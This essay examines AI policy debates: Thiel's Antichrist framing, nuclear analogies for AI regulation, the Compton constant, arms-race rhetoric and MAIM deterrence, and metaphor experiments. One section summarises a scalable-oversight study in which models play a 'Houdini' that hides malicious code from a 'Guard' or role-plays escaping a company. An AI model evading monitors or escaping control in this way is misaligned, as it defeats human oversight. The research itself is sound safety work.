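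Nehemiah's story is also less peaceful than Leo's use of it. The builders carried weapons because hostile neighbours threatened to attack, and Nehemiah told those neighbours that they had no share in Jerusalem. This fits badly with Leo's wish to "disarm" AI and include everyone. A national security official could read the same chapters as an argument for building defences and keeping rivals out.

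Calling people legionnaires of the Antichrist makes it much harder for them to reply. Thiel doesn't accuse Yudkowsky of knowingly serving evil, but good intentions are no defence, because the Antichrist is supposed to look kind. Thiel has said the Antichrist would probably present as a great humanitarian, even as an effective altruist. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has put a lot of money into AI safety.

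Bayes' rule shows why these signs are weak evidence. Suppose the Antichrist would certainly promise safety, and 95% of honest regulators would too. Hearing the promise then multiplies the odds that one is dealing with the Antichrist by 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, so a 1% chance rises to about 1.05%. Thiel and Wolfe list people whom Christians have identified as the Antichrist, including Nero, Muhammad, several popes, Napoleon and Franklin D. Roosevelt. They say pamphleteers used the Antichrist to attack their enemies, but they don't explain how Thiel's own choices differ.

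Thiel's comments on Leo show how little room this leaves for compromise. On June 30, 2026, he told the Aspen Ideas Festival that the pope was inadvertently acting as a "Chinese communist agent". According to National Catholic Reporter, drawing on CNN, his reasoning was that American policymakers might listen to the encyclical while Chinese leaders ignored it, so it would slow down only the American side. The audience laughed. To Faggioli, the remark reflected a wartime mentality in which anyone who isn't working with us is working for the enemy.

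Leo had asked for an international framework, which is meant to bind both the United States and China. Thiel may be right that China would not join one, but his two objections together rule out almost any restraint on AI. He argues that the United States would help China by regulating alone, and that regulating jointly with China would lay the foundations of a world state.

Someone who fears a world state could still ask for a treaty that expires after five years, covers only the largest data centres, and lets any country withdraw. Negotiators often argue about such terms. But the terms become pointless once one side believes the other is working for the Antichrist, because it would not trust him to let the treaty expire.

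## How well does the atomic bomb fit AI?

Peter Thiel traces the demand for a world authority back to the atomic bomb. Many people who want rules for AI also cite the bomb, but they see its history as a partial success. Governments agreed to treaties and inspections to limit nuclear weapons, and no country has used one in war since August 1945.

### One sentence and two agencies

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence warning, *Statement on AI Risk*. It reads, in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. According to the organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they included Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google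 DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership.

The sentence compares priorities, not how AI and bombs work. Someone could sign it and think a virus was the better comparison. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, went further in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, saying that countries had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed the same level of effort. The linguist Emily Bender replied that "AI bros" were shouting "Look a monster!" to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias, as Columbia Journalism Review reported. Her accusation fits the company heads among the signatories better than the university researchers.

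Others wanted to copy particular institutions. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), while Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a counterpart to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*. The American commission licenses reactors and can refuse permission to run one. The IAEA sends inspectors to check that nuclear material in civil programmes doesn't end up in weapons, but it can't shut anything down. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. An IAEA for AI would therefore warn of danger, but somebody else would have to act on the warning.

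The bomb has also influenced how AI researchers see themselves. In 2023 Charlie Warzel wrote in *The Atlantic* that a generation of them treated Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* like a Bible. Politicians draw on the same history. In *Scientific American*'s "Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger", the US senator Ed Markey recalled that officials had ignored J. Robert Oppenheimer's calls for international control. He then asked Congress to pass his bills on the launch of nuclear weapons by AI, as well as those on children's privacy and biased algorithms, which have little to do with bombs.

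### The Doomsday Clock

Since 1947, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that veterans of the bomb project founded in 1945, has published a clock on which midnight stands for the end of civilization. On January 27, 2026, its board moved the hands from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest they have ever been (UChicago News, *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026*, 2026). The main statement lists "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" among several "apocalyptic dangers" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026).

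In the detailed section on AI in *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* worries that militaries will rely on opaque systems when deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, that somebody will use AI to design new pathogens, and that fake videos will make it harder to deal with any threat. The board also criticizes the American government for revoking an order on AI safety. The section doesn't discuss extinction by AI or a system that escapes human control. It presents AI mainly as making older dangers worse, and the danger to nuclear command connects AI to the bomb directly rather than by analogy.

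The clock itself has no unit. The board chooses the time by judgment, and nobody can say how much extra risk four seconds represents.

### Uranium and chips

Klyman and Piliero compared the two technologies and concluded that the differences matter more than the similarities. The similarity they take most seriously is that both depend on scarce physical inputs. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which few states can make. Training an advanced AI model takes many specialized chips, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing supply.

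This suggests that governments can limit who builds the most powerful systems by controlling chips, and that conclusion holds up fairly well. But Klyman and Piliero point out that the chipmaker Nvidia has repeatedly found ways around American export controls. Physics also limits how far the uranium needed for a bomb can be reduced, whereas engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. A limit that catches every dangerous project this year may miss some in a few years, so regulators would have to keep lowering it.

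Nuclear diplomacy also relies on a line between civil and military use. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium, and the United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries that receive nuclear technology and promise not to make the dangerous materials. The line is blurrier than Klyman and Piliero suggest, since India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Still, AI has no comparable line. A model that helps chemists find drugs may also help someone find nerve agents, so governments can't share only the safe part of the technology with other countries. They can forbid particular uses, as Markey's launch bill would, and require developers to test for dangerous abilities.

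### Why nobody can count copies

Nuclear inspectors work a little like auditors. For each plant they calculate

missing material = opening stock + received − shipped − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of highly enriched uranium, receives 40 kg and ships 60 kg. It should have 80 kg left. If inspectors find 55 kg, 25 kg is missing, roughly the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb.

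Somebody who steals an AI model copies its weights, the numbers that training produced, and leaves the originals where they were. The closing stock is therefore unchanged, and the formula for missing material gives zero. If the developer has published the weights, nobody needs to steal them, and users can cheaply remove the safeguards by training the model a little more.

In 2024 Klyman and Piliero wrote that many models just one generation behind the best were free to download. The best downloadable models now trail the best closed models that companies have released by a matter of months, though they are further behind the models that companies have not released. By contrast, the Soviet Union needed four years to match the American bomb, even though its spies had obtained the design, because it still had to make the plutonium.

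Once a company has released a capability, trying to restrict it to a few actors may gain only a few months. Limits on training, checks before release, and good security for weights that a company doesn't want to publish are more useful because they take effect before anyone can copy the capability. Klyman and Piliero are mostly concerned with people misusing AI, and they prefer agreements about behaviour, such as a promise by the United States and China to limit AI in influence operations. Such a promise would do little about a superintelligence that acts against everyone's wishes. For that danger, control over chips matters more, and the nuclear comparison is more useful than they allow.

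### Owners and evidence

Companies built 51 of the notable AI models of 2023 and governments built two. Private firms also did much of the work on the atomic bomb, and DuPont built the reactors that made its plutonium, but the government owned the result. Klyman and Piliero conclude that a ban on spreading AI would be much harder to enforce than a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. They suggest borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space.

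In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, which showed that a government can restrict privately owned AI. This power is close to licensing, even without a licensing law. The nuclear-style regulator Altman proposed therefore looks less far-fetched than it did in 2024, at least within one country.

The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki also left no doubt about what the bomb could do. Governments wrote the nuclear rules afterwards, and Klyman and Piliero hope that AI rules won't require a similar catastrophe. That may be possible, since the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons from orbit before any country had put one there. Klyman and Piliero also wanted the two leading AI powers to warn each other of dangerous incidents, as the American and Soviet navies agreed to do in 1972 after a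 series of collisions and near-collisions between their ships. A channel for reporting incidents does much less than an inspectorate, but the two countries agreed to one without a city being destroyed first.

Other precedents are less encouraging. Klyman and Piliero recommend the Biological Weapons Convention as a possible model, although it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then ran a huge secret programme to make biological weapons.

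Their comparison also leaves out the main reason people fear extinction from AI. A bomb has no goals, stays in its silo until somebody launches it, and can't deceive an inspector. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the idea of permissive action links, coded locks that stop unauthorized people from using a weapon. Jason Matheny, a former White House official, has said that rivals should find and share the equivalent for AI. This is a good proposal for keeping terrorists away from a model, but a lock on a superintelligence would also have to stop the superintelligence itself, which might work out the code or persuade somebody to enter it.

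### Could a bomb set the air on fire?

The fear of losing control of AI does resemble one episode in the history of the bomb, when the scientists asked whether their own experiment could kill everybody.

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss nuclear weapons. One of them, Hans Bethe, described the meeting to Horgan in 1991 (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and make more nuclei fuse. Oppenheimer called this "a terrible possibility" and went to Michigan to see his superior, Arthur Compton. (Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the visit to July 1943, a year later than Bethe did.) By the time Oppenheimer returned, Bethe had calculated that the idea was incredibly unlikely.

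The calculation depends on whether the reaction would produce energy faster than it lost it. Physicists expressed this as

safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy produced

As long as the factor is above 1, the fire goes out. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so very few get close enough to fuse. The hot electrons around them also give off radiation, and most of it escapes because air is transparent.

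In a report of August 1946, thirteen months after the first test, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin examined whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Wherever they were unsure of a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger. According to *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020), even at 11 billion kelvins the air would lose about a thousand times as much energy as it produced. This ratio, the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 at roughly ten times that temperature but stayed above 1. A real bomb reaches tens of millions of kelvins. The three physicists still asked for more work, because the argument was complicated and they had few measurements to support it.

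At the Trinity test in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. When the flash came, Emilio Segrè briefly thought it had, as he recalls in Harvard Gazette's *Now I have become death, the destroyer of the worlds* (2025). Bethe said he was worried only about a component he had helped to design.

### Three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in a Sunday magazine that Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work went on.

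There are good reasons to doubt this. Nautilus points out that many of the quotations in Buck's interview repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. When a radiation physicist revived the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was "simply impossible", not a matter of probabilities. Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, agreed. His *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (1975) describes a computer simulation of a bomb more than seven times as powerful as any ever tested. In the simulation, the nitrogen stopped burning after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy.

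Bethe was more cautious soon after the war. According to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In a later interview for Web of Stories, Teller said the assurance had improved from "one in a million" to "one in many trillions". So physicists did sometimes attach loose numbers to the risk, but nobody has produced a wartime document containing Compton's limit.

Later writers have also misreported the figure. Horgan and a May 2025 *Guardian* report, reproduced in News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, give it as one in three million. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call the story apocryphal and give the figure as 3 × 10⁻⁵, or three in 100,000. The differences are easier to see when each probability is multiplied by the 2.3 billion people then alive to give expected deaths.

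| Version | Chance of ignition | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Buck's article of 1959 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 6,900 |
| Horgan and the *Guardian* | 1 in 3,000,000 | about 770 |
| Engels and colleagues | 3 in 100,000 | 69,000 |
| Bethe in his later letters | 0 | 0 |

The largest figure is 90 times the smallest, though all three come from the same anecdote.

Even the correct sum, 6,900, is an odd way to describe the gamble, because either nobody would have died from ignition or everybody would. It leaves out the people who would never have been born, and the fact that almost none of the 2.3 billion knew about the risk, let alone agreed to it. It also covers only the accident, not the bombs that worked as intended, which killed at least 150,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

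It also leaves out the chance that the physicists had made a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that a very small calculated risk should include this:

total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is)

Suppose the physicists' argument put the risk at zero but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error, and that such an error would have meant a 1% chance of ignition. The total risk would be 1 in 100,000, more than three times Compton's supposed limit. Weapons designers did make serious errors. In 1954 the American Castle Bravo test yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. An error of that size wouldn't have set the air on fire, though, since the safety margin was a factor of a thousand at temperatures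 far beyond any bomb's.

### A Compton constant for AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of Engels's co-authors, wants AI companies to make a similar calculation. The paper defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligence. Its value would depend on the system and the precautions around it, so it isn't a constant in the usual sense. Tegmark argues that it isn't enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". He hopes that calculations from several companies, made by an agreed method, would create political pressure for safety rules, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*.

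Engels and colleagues tried out one way to begin. They had language models play games in which a "Houdini" tries to get something past a "Guard". In one, Houdini hides a malicious feature in a computer program and the Guard looks for it. In another, Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a company. The researchers gave each model a rating for each role, as chess players have, and used the standard formula

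Guard's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

where H and G are the ratings of Houdini and the Guard. With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time, and if Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins one game in eleven.

They then estimated the chance of success if people used a trusted model to supervise a somewhat stronger one, which would supervise a stronger one still, and so on. Every step has to succeed. For a final system 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, the chance was 51.7% in a debating game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for the malicious code and 9.4% for the escape. The debating result is barely better than chance, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

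Tegmark has put the chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity at 90%, which is close to the failure rate in the last two games. But the games can't support such a figure on their own. In the escape game, a third language model made up the story and decided who had won, and a scientist named Dr. Anya Sharma appeared in 12% of all transcripts. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the game is very different from a real escape. They present the method as a first step and want to try it in more realistic settings.

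Their paper makes a useful further point about repetition. Trinity was a single event, while companies keep building new AI systems. If each new generation carries the same chance *p* of a permanent loss of control, and a generation takes time τ, the odds of still being in control fall to one half after

half-life = τ × ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

If a new generation of AI arrives every six months and each has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the cumulative chance reaches 50% in about 3.3 years. If the chance per generation is three in a million, it takes about 115,000 years.

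### Physics and judgment

Current estimates for AI are far above three in a million, except among people who dismiss the danger. Yann LeCun considers the risk negligible. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put it at 10% to 20%. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that survival was "unattainable", and Lawfare reports that he has remained about as pessimistic since. The economist Charles Jones says that average estimates among experts exceed 10%, depending on the exact question. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is at least 33,000 times Compton's supposed limit.

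The two numbers come from different kinds of reasoning, so their ratio doesn't mean that AI is 33,000 times as dangerous as the Trinity test seemed in 1945. The physicists knew the forces between nuclei, so they could assume the worst about everything they hadn't measured and still find that the fire would go out. For more ordinary dangers, engineers can rely on experience. American regulators want the chance of reactor core damage to be below 1 in 10,000 per year, and engineers can estimate that chance partly from how often pumps and valves have failed.

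AI researchers have no equation that predicts which goals a system will learn, and no record of superintelligences that failed. They also can't rule out disaster by assuming the worst case, because a system that wants to escape and is smarter than its guards probably will. They have to judge how likely the worst case is, and they disagree almost completely about that. An average of their answers is a useful summary of opinion, but it doesn't measure the risk.

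A company that published a Compton constant today would therefore mostly be publishing its own judgment, and it could choose assumptions that gave a reassuring answer. Publishing the constant might still be worthwhile if the company also had to publish its assumptions. Outsiders could then see, for example, that the whole result depended on a monitor catching 99% of attempts to deceive it, and they could test the monitor.

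Poor evidence about the risk also doesn't excuse people who believe it is high. Compton reportedly said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, Nielsen (2023) recalls a senior employee of an AI start-up who put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Nielsen asked why they worked there, and the employee answered that in the meantime they got to have a nice house and car.

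## Does talk of an arms race make a race more likely?

People use the atomic bomb to imagine what AI might do, and many politicians in Washington also conclude from its history that the United States should develop advanced AI first. They talk about an AI arms race with China and a new Manhattan Project, and some strategists propose a version of nuclear deterrence for AI. In an arms race, each rival builds more weapons because the other is building them, and both can end up worse off. Some researchers fear that describing AI this way could start a race that wouldn't otherwise happen.

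### From a Chinese plan to an "AI War"

Talk of an AI arms race spread after 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin said that the leading nation would "become the ruler of the world". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, soon published two rather different articles. *The Algorithms of August* (2018) forecast many AI arms races, though it compared AI itself to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a weapon. *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that believing in a race was more dangerous than falling behind, because the belief could push every country to deploy unsafe systems.

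Companies found the idea useful. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind China. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had a $249 million deal with the Pentagon, told Donald Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".

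### Two new Manhattan Projects

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program". The programme would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

A year later, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which the order also compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers with the government's scientific data so that researchers can train AI models and use them to speed up work on problems such as fusion energy and new materials. Its comparison implies little more than scale and urgency, whereas the commission's implies a rival and a single prize.

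The original Manhattan Project is an awkward model for winning a race, because for most of the project the Americans had no serious rival. They began because physicists feared that Germany would build a bomb. The German army gave up on building one in 1942, leaving only a modest reactor programme, and American intelligence officers worked this out in late 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered. A real race began after Hiroshima, when the Soviet Union sped up its own bomb project.

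### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, two months after his advertisement, Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. They opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, arguing that China would see it as a bid for domination and respond.

They proposed relying instead on "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side dared to launch its missiles because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state has a reason not to seek sole control of a superintelligence, because it can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start by hacking the computers that train the system and, if that failed, bomb the data centres.

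The comparison with nuclear deterrence hides an important difference. A nuclear power threatens to hit back after an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. A state practising MAIM has to act before its rival succeeds, so it needs to know how close the rival is. In a simple version, sabotage makes sense when

chance that the rival is about to succeed × loss if it does > cost of sabotage

Suppose the loss would be 100, and the harm from striking, including retaliation, would be 10. A government should then strike once it puts the chance of that loss above 10%. Two advisers who put the chance at 5% and 20% would recommend opposite policies. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are often inaccurate. A government that has spent years hearing about a race may also be quicker to believe the higher estimate.

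### The argument in steps

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the dangers of race talk from those of an actual race. They thought either could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or increase the risk of conflict. Spelled out, the argument that talk is dangerous even without a race goes like this:

1. Politicians and companies say that a rival is racing for a decisive lead in AI.
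2. Officials believe it, whether or not it is true.
3. For fear of losing, they loosen safety rules and avoid cooperating with the rival.
4. The rival notices and starts to race as well.
5. With both sides in a hurry, an accident or a war becomes more likely.

Safety can suffer as soon as officials loosen the rules, even if the rival never joins in.

Plenty of evidence shows that people talk this way and that officials believe them. Axios reported in January 2025 that every background conversation with President Biden's senior staff "came back to China". Officials also cite the race to argue against rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that America should "outrace" China in innovation and not burden developers with "European-style regulations".

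It is harder to show that the talk changed what they did. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests on powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the reason he gave was that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how risky their use was. Companies also have commercial reasons to oppose safety rules, and would probably have opposed them even if China had no AI industry.

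Talk of a race can support opposing policies. To win the race, Biden's officials restricted exports of advanced chips to China. David Sacks, who became Trump's AI adviser, thought winning meant getting the world to run on American technology, and the Trump administration later allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

After nine years of American talk about an AI race, the evidence that China has responded by racing is weak. Transformer reports that AI+, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state effort to build AGI would need. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba do say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had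 put $13 billion into OpenAI. The argument may be wrong about how rivals respond, or China may not have responded yet. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper behind much of Transformer's article, so the article isn't fully independent support for his earlier argument. It does also quote China specialists who agree with him.

The evidence on cooperation is mixed. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. When it came out, Samm Sacks, an American China specialist, was at an AI conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant remarked that this wording made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's comment, but it describes the effect we would expect from Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. However, the American and Chinese governments agreed in 2026 on a channel for reporting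 AI incidents, although talk of a race had not diminished.

The claim that rushing leads to accidents rests mainly on reasoning. Rendall and colleagues cite a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which competing teams skimp on safety to finish first. They also quote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind, much as some people during the Cold War said "Better dead than Red".

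### When a word can change the outcome

Whether the talk matters depends on what each side stands to gain by rushing. The two firms in the Moloch game can also be two countries, A and B, with the same payoffs. In the mild version, both countries lose 3 for each one that rushes. In the severe version, both lose 10 if one or both rush.

Let *q* be the chance, in A's opinion, that B will rush. A can then expect:

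| | If A is careful | If A rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Mild accident | 6 − 7*q* | 7 − 7*q* |
| Severe accident | 6 − 14*q* | −4*q* |

If the accident is mild, rushing is always the better choice, as it was for the firms, so speeches about B's intentions won't change what A does. If the accident is severe, A does better by being careful as long as *q* is below 60%. At 50%, being careful is worth −1 and rushing −2. If a senator then persuades A that *q* is really 70%, being careful is worth −3.8 and rushing −2.8, so A rushes. B may not have intended to rush until it saw A do so.

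Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, attribute the first kind of reasoning to people who favour racing. They reply that racing is riskier than its supporters think and makes rivals more likely to race. AI Impacts, a research group, distinguishes a situation whose incentives are those of an arms race from one in which people are just racing. "We have to win" excuses endangering others only when the incentives are those of an arms race, if at all.

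People who think a rushed AI could cause extinction have the most reason to worry about the word "race". Those who think an accident would be mild and the prize large can consistently say that the word changes nothing. The model leaves out how little governments trust speeches. A government would learn more from a rival's orders for chips than from anything the rival's senators said.

### The case that the race is real

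Defenders of the word "race" can point to what both governments are doing. In September 2026 Trump announced that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that America was ahead of China. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had written earlier that year that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. Zhang (2026) describes the restrictions America placed in April on electronics-testing laboratories in China and Hong Kong, and Beijing's sharp protests. She sees the two countries as competing to control the next generation of AI. Chinese companies are serious rivals too. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese in April 2026.

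If all this is true, gentler language in newspapers would not stop anyone from competing. Some people also argue that the United States ought to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that if the country had a healthy lead, it could use some of that time to work on safety when the most dangerous work began. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) summarizes the political scientist Sarah Kreps's argument that much of the danger lies in the long period before AGI when nobody knows who is ahead, so moving faster could make things more stable. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, by contrast, teams took more risks when they knew more about each other's progress.

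The defenders are right that the competition is real, but they tend to confuse two kinds. Countries can compete over chips, customers and technical standards for decades, as they do in the car industry, whereas a race to superintelligence has a finish line, and the first to cross it supposedly dominates everyone else. The evidence usually given for a race to superintelligence is evidence of trade rivalry. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and its main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts these long-term economic aims with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Public plans can't rule out a secret project like the Manhattan Project.

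Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on the leading country being willing to give up part of its lead. A country that has justified every decision by the need to stay ahead will find that hard. Comparing AI to electricity instead of an arms race would leave out the danger of losing control, because people don't expect a power grid to acquire goals of its own.

### Wars on climate change and cancer

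Psychologists have tested war and race metaphors in other fields. In a study published in 2017, Stephen Flusberg, Teenie Matlock and Paul Thibodeau asked 3,000 Americans to read a short invented news article about cutting carbon emissions. The article described a "war against" climate change, a "race against" it, or the "issue" of climate change. According to The Conversation, the versions were otherwise the same except for matching phrases such as "combat" or "go after" excessive energy use. The researchers also varied whether the goals lay in the near or distant future.

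People who read about a war saw more urgency and risk than people who read about a race, and were more willing to change their own behaviour. Those who read the plain version tended to fall in between. The time horizon did not affect this result.

Fighting language did less good in research on cancer. Hauser and Schwarz (2015) ran three studies, reported in *The war on prevention*, on the effects of thinking of the disease as an enemy. In one, they asked a group of people, "What things would you do to fight against developing cancer?" and asked another group the same question without the metaphor. The first group listed fewer things that involve holding back, such as drinking less. In another, 313 people read about colorectal cancer, and some read that it involves "an enemy uprising" of abnormal cells. Medical Xpress' *War metaphors for cancer hurt certain prevention behaviors* (2014) reports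 that those readers were less willing to limit red meat and alcohol, and no more willing to go for screening or treatment.

Hauser and Schwarz also found that describing the self-limiting behaviours themselves as ways of fighting an enemy made them more appealing, which partly remedied the problem. In four later studies, with about 1,000 people, they found that battle metaphors made cancer treatment seem more difficult. In one of these studies, the metaphors also made people more inclined to think they could do little to prevent the disease. Schwarz told USC Dornsife that "you don't eat salad" when you are trying to beat bad odds, because you want big weapons.

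The cancer studies are more relevant to AI than the climate study, because much of AI safety consists of holding back, such as delaying a release until testers have finished or not building a system at all. If people who picture an enemy lose interest in restraint, officials who picture China as the enemy may too. But the studies measured what ordinary people said they would do about their own health, and officials have advisers and more time to think.

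Moreover, the enemy in both fields was the problem itself. Climate change threatens everybody, and the equivalent for AI would be a war on the risk of losing control of it. In the arms race metaphor, China is the enemy and AI is the weapon. The climate result might encourage safety campaigners to use war language about the danger, but it is almost no evidence of what such language does when it is used about a country.

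In two large US survey experiments reported in Kalmoe, Gubler and Wood's *Toward conflict or compromise* (2018), violent metaphors made aggressive supporters of a party less willing to compromise. This gives some support to the claim that race talk makes cooperation harder, though the experiments concerned political parties and the effect depended on the reader's temperament. In a smaller experiment on climate change, described in Lancaster University's *The climate battle in America*, war metaphors made Republicans especially anxious but were more likely to change Democrats' attitudes.

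Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2018) reviewed such work in *War metaphors in public discourse* and concluded that the effects depend on context, so it is a mistake to judge all war metaphors alike. For AI, the experiments make it plausible that a change of wording could shift what people say they support. They can't show that it would change a defence budget, or how the Chinese government would react if it did.

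### Is "disarm" a military metaphor?

Pope Leo XIV wants to end the arms race and the language that goes with it, but he chose a military word to say so. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, he argues that regulating AI isn't enough and that it "must be disarmed and made accessible". Catholic Digest's *Magnifica humanitas* notes that the term recurs often, applied to words, the race for algorithms and military arsenals. Leo knew it was forceful and, according to the Davao Catholic Herald, said that the gravity of the moment required words capable of "awakening consciences".

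Only the arsenals can be disarmed literally. In the other cases, "disarm" is a military metaphor that implies somebody is already armed, without specifying who. AI could be the weapon, in which case the people to disarm are the governments and companies that hold it, or AI could itself be the armed party, which is closer to the fear of losing control. *‘AI needs to be disarmed’* quotes Leo's own definition, "preventing it from dominating humanity", and he adds that this doesn't mean rejecting technology. His definition fits the second reading, although most of the encyclical fits the first.

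Still, the race metaphor suggests speeding up, while the disarmament metaphor that replaces it suggests putting something down. Hauser and Schwarz's partial remedy gives some reason to think this could work, since people liked restraint better when it was described in terms of fighting. But laying down a weapon isn't fighting, and an audience that already believes in the race may hear a request to surrender. Negotiators usually deal with that fear by having both sides disarm together and check on each other. For missiles, they could agree on a number to destroy and send inspectors to watch. Under Leo's definition, inspectors would have nothing to count, so governments that wanted to disarm AI would first have to decide which systems or uses they were giving up.

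## Do these images change what the public thinks?

The experiments on war metaphors dealt with climate change, cancer and party politics, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. The best-known experiment on metaphor and public policy is about crime, and researchers have argued for years over whether its result holds up. Since 2020 researchers have also tested warnings about AI itself, but most of these studies compared whole messages, and very few isolated the effect of an image.

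### Beasts and viruses

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) began by asking 28 people what a city should do about a real virus or a real wild beast. For the virus, everyone suggested finding the source and preventing the spread, for example by teaching better hygiene. For the beast, everyone suggested capturing it and then killing or caging it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky wanted to know whether people would suggest similar remedies for crime.

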